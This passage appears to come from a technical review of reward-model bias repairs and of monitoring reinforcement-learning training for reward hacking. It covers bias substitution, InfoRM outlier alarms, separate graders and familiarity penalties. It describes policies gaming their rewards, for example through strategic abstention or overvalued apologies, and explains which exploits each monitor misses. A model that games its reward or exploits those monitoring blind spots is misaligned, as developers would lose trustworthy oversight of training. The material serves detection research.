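| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

The paper's label "bias substitution" is broader than it sounds because a shift in either direction counts. A repair that happened to reduce a second bias would also go in the right-hand column. In the invented case with positive correlation, the repair reduces both biases, but it would still count as bias substitution if quality stayed the same.

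The outcome can also depend on the data the developer used to estimate the weight. In one simulation, the reward included a squared term for the feature being removed. Moving the audit data's average for that feature from 0 to −1.5 changed its estimated weight from 1.0 to −1.4. This changed the outcome from harmful substitution to contaminated success, even though the method, reward model and policy were the same.

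### Why audit scores can't tell these outcomes apart

*Reward Bias Substitution* proves that no score calculated only from the audit distribution can distinguish successful mitigation from contaminated success, harmful substitution or overcorrection. This holds even if the true quality of every audited response is known. The proof constructs four situations that look identical in the audit but have different outcomes.

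True quality is a feature $\phi_3$, and the reward model outputs $\phi_1 + \phi_2 + \phi_3$, so $\phi_1$ and $\phi_2$ are biases of equal weight. All three features are independent in the audit data. The repair removes $\phi_1$, leaving $\phi_2 + \phi_3$. The audit data, the reward before and after repair, and the true quality are the same in all four situations, so any score computed from them is also the same.

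Only the starting policy differs, through the correlations between features in its responses. The table applies the formula $\Sigma g/\lambda$ with $\lambda = 1$.

| Correlation of $\phi_1$ with $\phi_2$ | Correlation of $\phi_1$ with quality | Other bias, original reward | Other bias, repaired | Quality, original reward | Quality, repaired | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Successful mitigation |
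| −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | Contaminated success |
| −0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.25 | 1.0 | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.0 | Overcorrection |

The correlation in the middle two rows is −0.5 here and +0.5 in the paper. The change of sign makes the other bias grow instead of shrink, but the proof still holds.

After the repair, the other bias and the quality are both 1.0 in every row. The outcomes differ only because the original reward would have led to different policies. A developer therefore can't identify the outcome by testing only the repaired policy, and needs to optimize against both rewards and compare the resulting policies. The paper proves that this comparison identifies the outcome, provided the developer measures true quality and every relevant spurious feature.

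The theorem applies only when the audited responses don't come from the starting policy. If they do, and $\lambda$ is known, one can estimate both optimized policies by weighting each audited response in proportion to $\exp(r/\lambda)$. These estimates become unreliable when the optimized policy gives high probability to responses that are rare under the starting policy.

Despite the theorem, an audit score can still be a fair predictor on average, even if it fails to certify a particular repair. The paper cites an experiment by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models trained on labels with different amounts of noise. Accuracy on RewardBench had a rank correlation of 0.75 with how well the models guided best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with how well they guided reinforcement learning.

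Scores based only on rankings also fail to detect changes in the scale of the reward. Halving every reward leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on the policy as doubling the KL penalty. Removing a feature usually changes the spread of the rewards, so it can change how strongly the policy optimizes everything else. In the two-feature case with negative correlation, the repair reduces the reward's standard deviation from 0.87 to 0.60. Scaling the repaired reward back up to its old spread would make confidence rise by 0.87 instead of 0.60.

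### A length penalty that lowered accuracy

The same paper reports a training experiment with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct as the policy and the leading Skywork model, Skywork-Llama-8B, as the reward model. The researchers used GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several responses to the same prompt, and sampled four responses per prompt. They subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points of reward for every 100 tokens and trained for 600 steps, with four random seeds at each penalty strength.

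They then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions from MMLU and open trivia questions from TriviaQA. On the trivia questions, each policy also had to state how likely its answer was to be right.

| Measure | Before training | No penalty | Penalty of 4 | Penalty of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length (tokens) | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| MMLU accuracy (%) | 60 | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| TriviaQA accuracy (%) | 56 | 56 | 52 | 41 |
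| Average stated confidence (%) | 81 | 80 | 82 | 84 |

The penalty shortened answers as intended, and a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have approved it. But at the higher strength, the policy lost 15 points of accuracy on open questions while becoming slightly more confident. Its confidence also became a worse guide to correctness, as the chance that a correct answer had higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 72% to 65%. Training without the penalty had none of these effects, so the penalty caused them.

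It is less certain that pressure moved from length to confidence. The gap between stated confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, but 15 of those came from the fall in accuracy. The researchers expected a shift towards confidence because reward models tend to penalize hedging, and a length penalty also discourages it. They didn't check whether the reward model's preference for confidence drove the change, or whether the policy refused more questions.

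The results also depended on the strength of the penalty. At 8 points, answers were shorter than before training, so the penalty more than cancelled the growth in length that training causes. At 4 points, their length was close to the starting level, and the changes in confidence and accuracy were at or near the threshold of statistical significance. Results at 8 points also varied widely between seeds, with a 95% interval for TriviaQA accuracy from 29% to 52%. The experiment clearly shows that a repair can reduce the targeted bias and still do harm elsewhere, but it is weaker evidence about where the optimization pressure went.

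Sycophancy, measured by how often the policy abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, didn't change significantly. The link between short answers and endorsement in the Reddit data therefore didn't carry over to this measure.

A repair can also fail on the feature it targets. In the researchers' best-of-64 tests of five reward models, the length regression left a length bias among responses to the same prompt, and often reversed its direction. On general instructions, all three Skywork models went from slightly favouring longer responses to favouring shorter ones. On school mathematics, all five models ended up favouring longer solutions. With the AllenAI model, the selected solution was correct 67.9% of the time, down from 71.5%.

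### Thirty published repairs

The researchers then reviewed 30 papers on reducing bias in preference learning. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the researchers' own best-of-64 tests. Twelve reported a better policy but didn't measure enough other features to rule out substitution. The remaining 13 didn't isolate the repair's effect on the policy. None measured stated confidence in the policy's responses, the feature a length penalty seems most likely to affect.

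This review shows that successful mitigation is unproven, but it doesn't show that success is rare, and some of the 12 methods may well have removed a bias cleanly. One of them, CROME, tracked refusals of harmless requests, which rose by 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points, so any substitution there was small.

Correcting several biases at once leaves fewer for optimization to exploit. But the developer has to know about all of them, and a test can then show only that no measured feature got worse.

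### Giving similar responses the same score

A developer can avoid naming biases by making the reward less sensitive to small differences. Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Discretizing Reward Models*, argue that many reward models are oversensitive, meaning they give different scores to equally good responses. In one of their examples, an early Skywork model scored answers to a request for a 2019 Wimbledon winner. It gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah, who won the men's doubles, −19.3. Both answers are correct, but a policy trained on these scores would learn to prefer Djokovic. Farah also scored below Jack Sock, a wrong answer that received −18.8.

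Ordinary benchmarks mostly compare good responses with bad ones, so they don't reveal this fault. The researchers propose two measures. Discriminative ability is the probability that the better of two responses scores higher by more than a tolerance $\epsilon$. Specificity is the probability that two equally good responses score within $\epsilon$ of each other. On the Wimbledon question, with a tolerance of 3 points, the Skywork model's discriminative ability was 83.3% but its specificity was only 25%.

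A reward model can order every unequal pair correctly and still be oversensitive. Suppose quality $u$ comes in whole steps, and the reward is

$$r = s\,u + d + \eta,$$

where $s$ is the value of one step, $d$ is a constant for the prompt, and $\eta$ is an error always smaller than $s/2$. The error can't reverse the order of responses from different steps, so accuracy on such pairs is 100%. Within a step, however, $\eta$ alone decides which response scores higher. If $\eta$ depends on something easy to learn, such as style, the policy can raise its reward by changing style instead of improving quality.

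Ignoring small gaps only partly solves this. If $\eta$ is spread evenly over its range and the tolerance $\epsilon$ is measured as a fraction of a step, discriminative ability between neighbouring steps is $1 - \epsilon^2/2$ and specificity is $\epsilon(2-\epsilon)$. Their average is highest at a tolerance of two thirds of a step, which gives 78% and 89%. A threshold midway between two steps achieves 100% on both, because responses on the same side of it get the same score.

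In practice nobody knows where the steps are, so Viswanathan and colleagues estimate them with Monte Carlo dropout. This technique scores a response repeatedly while randomly switching off parts of the network, and the variation between runs indicates how uncertain the score is. The method uses this uncertainty to group the responses and gives every response in a group the same reward. It requires no retraining and works with any neural reward model.

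On the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, grouping made several popular reward models less oversensitive. It also modestly reduced their ability to discriminate between responses, because it sometimes merges responses that differ in quality, but the average of the two measures improved. The researchers then trained policies on a reward for following instructions mixed with a smaller reward for an irrelevant style. The policy trained on the raw mixture adopted the style and neglected the instructions, while the one trained on grouped rewards kept following them. In more realistic training, tested on instruction following and two sets of mathematics problems, grouped rewards were never significantly worse than raw ones and were often much better.

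Like an ensemble, this repair can weaken a bias that nobody has identified. It also reduces the risk of substitution, because all small preferences within a group lose their influence at the same time, regardless of how the features are correlated. The gains suggest that small preferences among similar responses cause some of the damage in training, but they don't show whether those preferences follow a few rules or many.

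Grouping is much less useful against a large bias. If a reward model consistently scores a long wrong answer far above a short correct one, repeated scoring will probably keep them in separate groups and preserve the error. If their scores are close enough to merge, the answers tie and the policy learns to prefer neither.

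## Monitoring for reward errors during reinforcement learning

Some reward errors appear only once a policy has started to exploit them, so developers also look for them during training. They can't detect these errors from the reward itself, because it rises whether the policy is improving or exploiting an error. *What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of failures in reinforcement learning, describes a model whose reward was about 0.50 at step 1,000, while its exact-match accuracy on held-out questions had fallen from about 26.8% at step 500 to 19.9%.

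A developer therefore needs a separate measurement to detect reward errors. Tracking a suspected bias, such as length, shows what has changed, but misses any bias the developer isn't tracking. A more general measurement, such as how much responses differ from the starting model's, can detect an error nobody has described, but the developer then has to find the cause.

### Tracking suspected biases

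The simplest method is to have the policy answer a fixed set of prompts at regular intervals. The developer measures how long the answers are, how often they hedge or agree with a mistaken user, and how often they contain particular words. After a repair, the developer should also measure features that the repair did not target.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) tracked answer length, citations and legal jargon while training a model for legal reasoning. Answers grew by 86 words on average, with more citations and jargon, while accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. The paper describes the model's exploit as strategic abstention, which none of the three features measures directly. Tracking them would have warned a developer that something was wrong but wouldn't have identified the fault. Similarly, in *What Broke & Why*, doubling the maximum response length didn't prevent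 another collapse, because the fault was in the reward's structure.

A developer can check whether the reward depends on a feature by editing that feature in the policy's latest responses and scoring them again. This is the counterfactual test from earlier sections, applied to the policy's current outputs instead of a fixed audit set. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes one such method, Evaluator Stress Tests, which applies controlled edits during training. The developer still needs a list of features to test, and the survey calls addressing them one at a time an unsustainable game of "whack-a-mole".

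### Alarms that need no list

The KL divergence from the starting model is the most common general measure of how much a model has changed during training. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) cites earlier work in which quality first rose with the square root of the divergence, then stalled or fell beyond a certain point. The paper studies how that point depends on the amount of preference data used to train the reward model. A divergence limit that suits one reward model may therefore be too loose for another trained on less data.

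A low divergence doesn't prove that a run is safe. Between steps 15 and 45 of the legal training run, the logged KL divergence rose only from 0.001 to 0.007, but the number of correct answers to 84 held-out questions fell from 42 to 28. Training software often logs divergence per token. If it did so here, 0.007 would come to about 2 over a 300-token answer, but a developer watching the logged number would still have seen almost no sign of the decline. Kwa and colleagues had proved that a policy can gain reward from extremely rare responses with almost no divergence.

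Another option is to score the policy's responses with a grader that isn't used in training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) did this for policies rewarded for satisfying checklists. In a medical run, the separate score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training reward kept rising to 72%. In a science run, the separate score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps. This method doesn't require knowing what went wrong, but it can't detect errors that both graders share, and reward models share many. Checking for disagreement among several reward models has the same limitation.

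Human auditors don't necessarily share those errors, but they can read only a small sample of responses. The results in *Chasing the Tail* (2025) are a reason to choose high-scoring ones. In its analysis, a reward that ranked the best responses in reverse order could look acceptable at a small KL divergence, but the policy's win rate collapsed as the divergence grew. Ranking the best responses correctly was enough to guide training well. Suppose 1% of responses are badly overrated and all of them score in the top 2%. Fifty responses chosen at random will include an average of 0.5 overrated ones, while fifty chosen at random from the top 2% will include about 25.

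Developers can also train a detector on examples of reward hacking. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026), one policy searches for exploits while a second network learns to recognize them from the reward model's internal representations, then reduces the reward for suspicious responses. *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations* (2026) instead applies classifiers to the policy's internal state at each token, since a response can look plausible while the policy exploits its reward. Both approaches may fail on exploits unlike their training examples.

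### How InfoRM finds unusual responses

InfoRM (Miao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) is a reward model that can also act as a general alarm for reward errors. It compresses each prompt and response into a short list of numbers and computes the score from that list alone. This compression, called an information bottleneck, is meant to keep what predicts people's preferences and discard everything else.

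Let $X$ be the text, $S$ its compressed form and $Y$ the preference label. Training aims to maximize

$$I(S;Y) - \beta\, I(X;S \mid Y),$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. The first term rewards information about the label, and the second penalizes any other information about the text. Neither can be calculated exactly, so training maximizes a substitute:

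$$\log\sigma\big(g(s_c)-g(s_r)\big) - \beta\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(S \mid x_c)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)+D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(S \mid x_r)\,\|\,\mathcal N(0,I)\big)\Big].$$

Here $x_c$ and $x_r$ are the chosen and rejected texts, $s_c$ and $s_r$ are their compressed forms, and $g$ is a small network that turns a compressed form into a score. The first part is the usual Bradley–Terry objective. The rest penalizes the model for keeping information about the text. For each of, say, 128 coordinates, the model outputs an average and a spread, then adds random noise of that spread. A detail of the text survives the noise only if the model moves the average away from zero or narrows the spread, and both increase the penalty. The model therefore learns to keep a detail only if it improves preference predictions enough to outweigh the penalty.

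The space of these compressed forms is called the latent space. In *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025), the researchers use it to compare a policy's responses with those of the model from which training began. They calculate the mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the starting model's responses in this space. For each new response $s$, they then calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance:

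$$d^2 = (s-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(s-\mu).$$

This measures distance in each direction relative to how much ordinary responses vary in that direction. If the coordinates are uncorrelated, it is the sum of their squared distances from the mean, each measured in standard deviations.

If the starting model's responses follow a Gaussian distribution in the latent space, $d^2$ follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom per coordinate. With 128 coordinates, $d^2$ averages 128 and exceeds about 168 1% of the time. The method flags any response whose p-value is below 0.01. The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) is the share of flagged responses, and a higher value is meant to indicate more severe reward hacking.

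If the Gaussian assumption holds, MOP should therefore be about 1% even with no hacking. To make the distribution closer to Gaussian, Miao and colleagues discard samples outside a high-probability region. Doing this before estimating the covariance would reduce the estimated spread and make ordinary responses look more unusual. For Gaussian data with 128 coordinates, keeping only the central 95% would raise the flagged share to about 1.4%. The researchers also apply a mapping that makes hacked responses stand out more, which could change the rate again. Measuring the false alarm rate on fresh responses from the starting model would be safer than assuming 1%.

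### Tests on four language models

The 2025 paper tested Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. After these models were trained against a standard reward model, the responses that GPT-4 identified as hacked lay far from the starting model's responses in InfoRM's latent space, while normal responses stayed close. This held for all four models on 15 datasets. The researchers also tracked MOP through training, on three datasets for every model and on all 15 for Llama 2. With a standard reward model, MOP typically stayed low at first and then rose sharply.

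They also used MOP to decide when to stop training Llama 2 against a standard reward model. On two datasets, stopping then produced better policies than continuing to train or adding a KL penalty, in GPT-4 evaluations.

The researchers then used the Mahalanobis distance as a penalty during training. MOP stayed low, but partly because the penalty directly discourages what MOP counts. GPT-4's comparisons are better evidence that the penalty helped. On harmlessness prompts, Llama 2 trained with InfoRM and the penalty beat the version without the penalty 39.2% of the time and lost 16.3%. On helpfulness prompts, the gap was smaller, with 28.2% wins and 24.2% losses. A developer who uses the distance as a penalty needs another way to detect reward errors, because training now favors errors that the distance doesn't register.

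The 2024 paper used an earlier measure, the Cluster Separation Index (CSI). It groups the policy's responses into clusters in the latent space and finds the centre of each. It then measures the ordinary (Euclidean) distance from each centre to the nearest response from the starting model, multiplies by the number of responses in the cluster, and adds up the results:

$$\mathrm{CSI} = \sum_i |C_i|\, d_i.$$

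In one run with a standard reward model, CSI jumped between steps 600 and 700, just as outliers appeared. The same pattern held across 16 datasets. The paper's stopping rule ends training when CSI changes by more than ten times its average previous change. If earlier changes averaged 2, a change of more than 20 would stop the run. This rule suits a sudden collapse, but a habit that grows steadily would never trigger it. Miao and colleagues also note that CSI involves some delay because it requires generating and encoding a set of test responses. In the 2025 paper, Mahalanobis distance separated individual hacked responses from normal ones much better than Euclidean distance did.

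The main weakness of both papers is how they identify hacked responses. GPT-4's instructions listed only three faults, all conspicuous: severe repetition, excessive caution and straying from the question. The agreement between outliers and GPT-4's labels is therefore good evidence that the alarm detects these faults, but little evidence that it detects flattery, invented facts or misplaced confidence. Miao and colleagues also present this agreement mainly in plots, which don't show what share of hacked responses the 1% threshold would catch.

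The alarm also depends on the bottleneck. The 2024 and 2025 papers both found that outliers in a standard reward model's internal space often weren't hacked responses. To use this alarm, a developer would therefore need to train an InfoRM model, even if another reward model guides the policy.

### Familiar styles and one-word habits

Neither paper tests whether a fluent, familiar style or a habit involving a single word would be flagged as an outlier. The calculations suggest that either could easily go undetected. With 128 coordinates, a typical response would have to move about 6.3 standard deviations in one direction to reach the cutoff. A habit that moved every response by three standard deviations would raise MOP from 1% to only about 4%.

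If InfoRM can't distinguish a persuasive wrong answer from a good one, the two will probably have similar compressed forms, so the wrong answer might not move at all in the compressed space. The bottleneck could also discard a word like "goblin" if the word didn't help InfoRM predict preferences, even if the reward model guiding the policy favoured it.

Reward errors can also change how often a policy writes a certain kind of response. The policies that Eisenstein and colleagues trained came to write far more lists, but an alarm that checks one response at a time is unlikely to flag this, because a list is an ordinary response.

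*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) provides the closest test of a phrase habit. A reward model had learned to overvalue apologies, and the policy exploited this until training collapsed. The policy's internal states for eight hacked responses differed clearly from those for eight normal ones. However, the case was extreme, the states came from the policy rather than InfoRM, and the policy's state for the same text also changed between training steps, so the result doesn't show that a mild habit would be detectable in InfoRM's internal space.

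Comparing averages should be more sensitive to small shifts that many responses share. If every response moves half a standard deviation in the same direction, MOP stays at about 1%, but the average of 500 responses moves by about 11 times its standard error. Shifts in different directions would mostly cancel in the average, though large ones would still produce individual outliers. Useful training also moves the average, so this test would raise an alarm in almost every successful run. It is therefore better for choosing what to inspect than for deciding when to stop training.

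A developer can look for overused words by comparing how often each word appears in responses from the model being trained and from the starting model. Suppose a word appears in one response in 1,000 and then becomes 175% more common, the increase OpenAI measured for "goblin". In 50,000 responses from each model, the number containing the word would rise from about 50 to 138. Chance would almost never produce such a large increase in any word, even if the developer checked 50,000 different words. This test could find a one-word habit without anyone naming the word in advance, but it wouldn't show whether the reward caused the habit.

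### Penalizing unfamiliar answers in best-of-n

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, apply the same suspicion of unusual responses to best-of-n sampling. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of ordinary responses. The network should predict familiar responses well and unfamiliar ones badly, so its error serves as a measure of unfamiliarity. The method subtracts this error from the reward:

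$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y)-T(x,y)\rVert^2,$$

where $T$ is the reward model's internal representation and $P$ is the prediction. This is a form of pessimism, the principle of assuming a low value when an estimate is uncertain.

The researchers trained the predictor on responses to GSM8K's training problems, then tested the method on GSM8K's test problems and two harder sets. The table gives accuracy in percent when choosing among up to 512 responses from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

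| Test | Reward only, best n | Reward only, n = 512 | Familiarity only, n = 512 | Both, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3 | 71.5 | 80.3 | 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 11.9 | 10.1 |
| BigBench-Hard | 17.3 | 1.7 | 22.1 | 11.0 |

The penalty prevented most of the decline on GSM8K. On the harder sets, the reward model had become so misleading that ignoring it and choosing the most familiar response worked best. Part of the gain may come from formatting. The prompt specified a format for the final answer, and Yu and colleagues note that familiarity helps remove answers that don't follow it. In one example, the reward model ranked a wrong, badly formatted solution first out of 1,000, and the penalty moved it to 996th.

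Which responses count as unfamiliar depends on the representation. With the same penalty weight, predicting the reward model's features gave 80.2% accuracy on GSM8K at n = 512, compared with 73.1% for predicting a random network's features. A more accurate predictor did not work better, because it could also reproduce the features of unusual responses.

The method can't distinguish an exploit from a good but unusual answer. Suppose a novel, correct proof scores 2 for reward and 3 for unfamiliarity, both in standard deviations, while a routine wrong answer scores 0.5 and −0.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the proof gets −1 and the routine answer gets 1, so the method chooses the wrong answer. Yu and colleagues criticize Huang and colleagues' earlier method for rejecting good responses that are slightly unusual. Their own method reduces this problem in their tests, but overall accuracy doesn't show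 how many novel correct answers it rejects.

Their theoretical result depends on the related assumption that the reward model is correct along familiar directions and wrong only along unfamiliar ones. A bias among ordinary responses, such as a preference for agreement, violates this assumption. The penalty would probably not correct this bias and might even reinforce it if agreement were common.

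### Choosing an alarm and paying for false ones

The best alarm depends on how the errors are distributed.

| Error pattern | Most suitable alarm | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Known feature bias | Feature counts, then edits to fresh responses | Ignores features not on the list |
| Unknown habit shared by many responses | Word frequencies or a shift in the average response | Also reacts to useful changes |
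| Topic-bound error | Separate grader, with results split by topic | Few samples per topic |
| Conspicuously abnormal responses | MOP | Overlooks errors that look familiar |
| Scattered, ordinary-looking errors | Separate grader's average score and human audits | Shared errors and the cost of audits |

Splitting the results by topic helps reveal errors confined to one topic, because a 30-point drop on a topic with 5% of the prompts lowers the overall average by only 1.5 points. If the errors are scattered, a developer may learn only that quality has fallen, since the errors have no common feature to find.

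Testing 20 features at 50 points in a run, with a 1% significance threshold, would produce about ten false alarms by chance. Flagging individual responses also produces false alarms. Suppose 50 of 10,000 responses are hacked, and an alarm catches 40 of them but also flags 1% of the rest. Roughly 100 of the 140 or so flagged responses would be ordinary.

If a person then reads the flagged responses, the review takes an hour or two. If the training system automatically lowers their reward, the policy may learn to avoid good answers that happen to be new. Stopping the run can be worse still, unless the developer has saved the model and can resume after an audit. In the medical run from *Rubric Dropout*, stopping at step 100 would have missed the improvement between then and step 240. Ignoring the real decline that followed lost about 3 points by step 600, compared with 22 in the science run.
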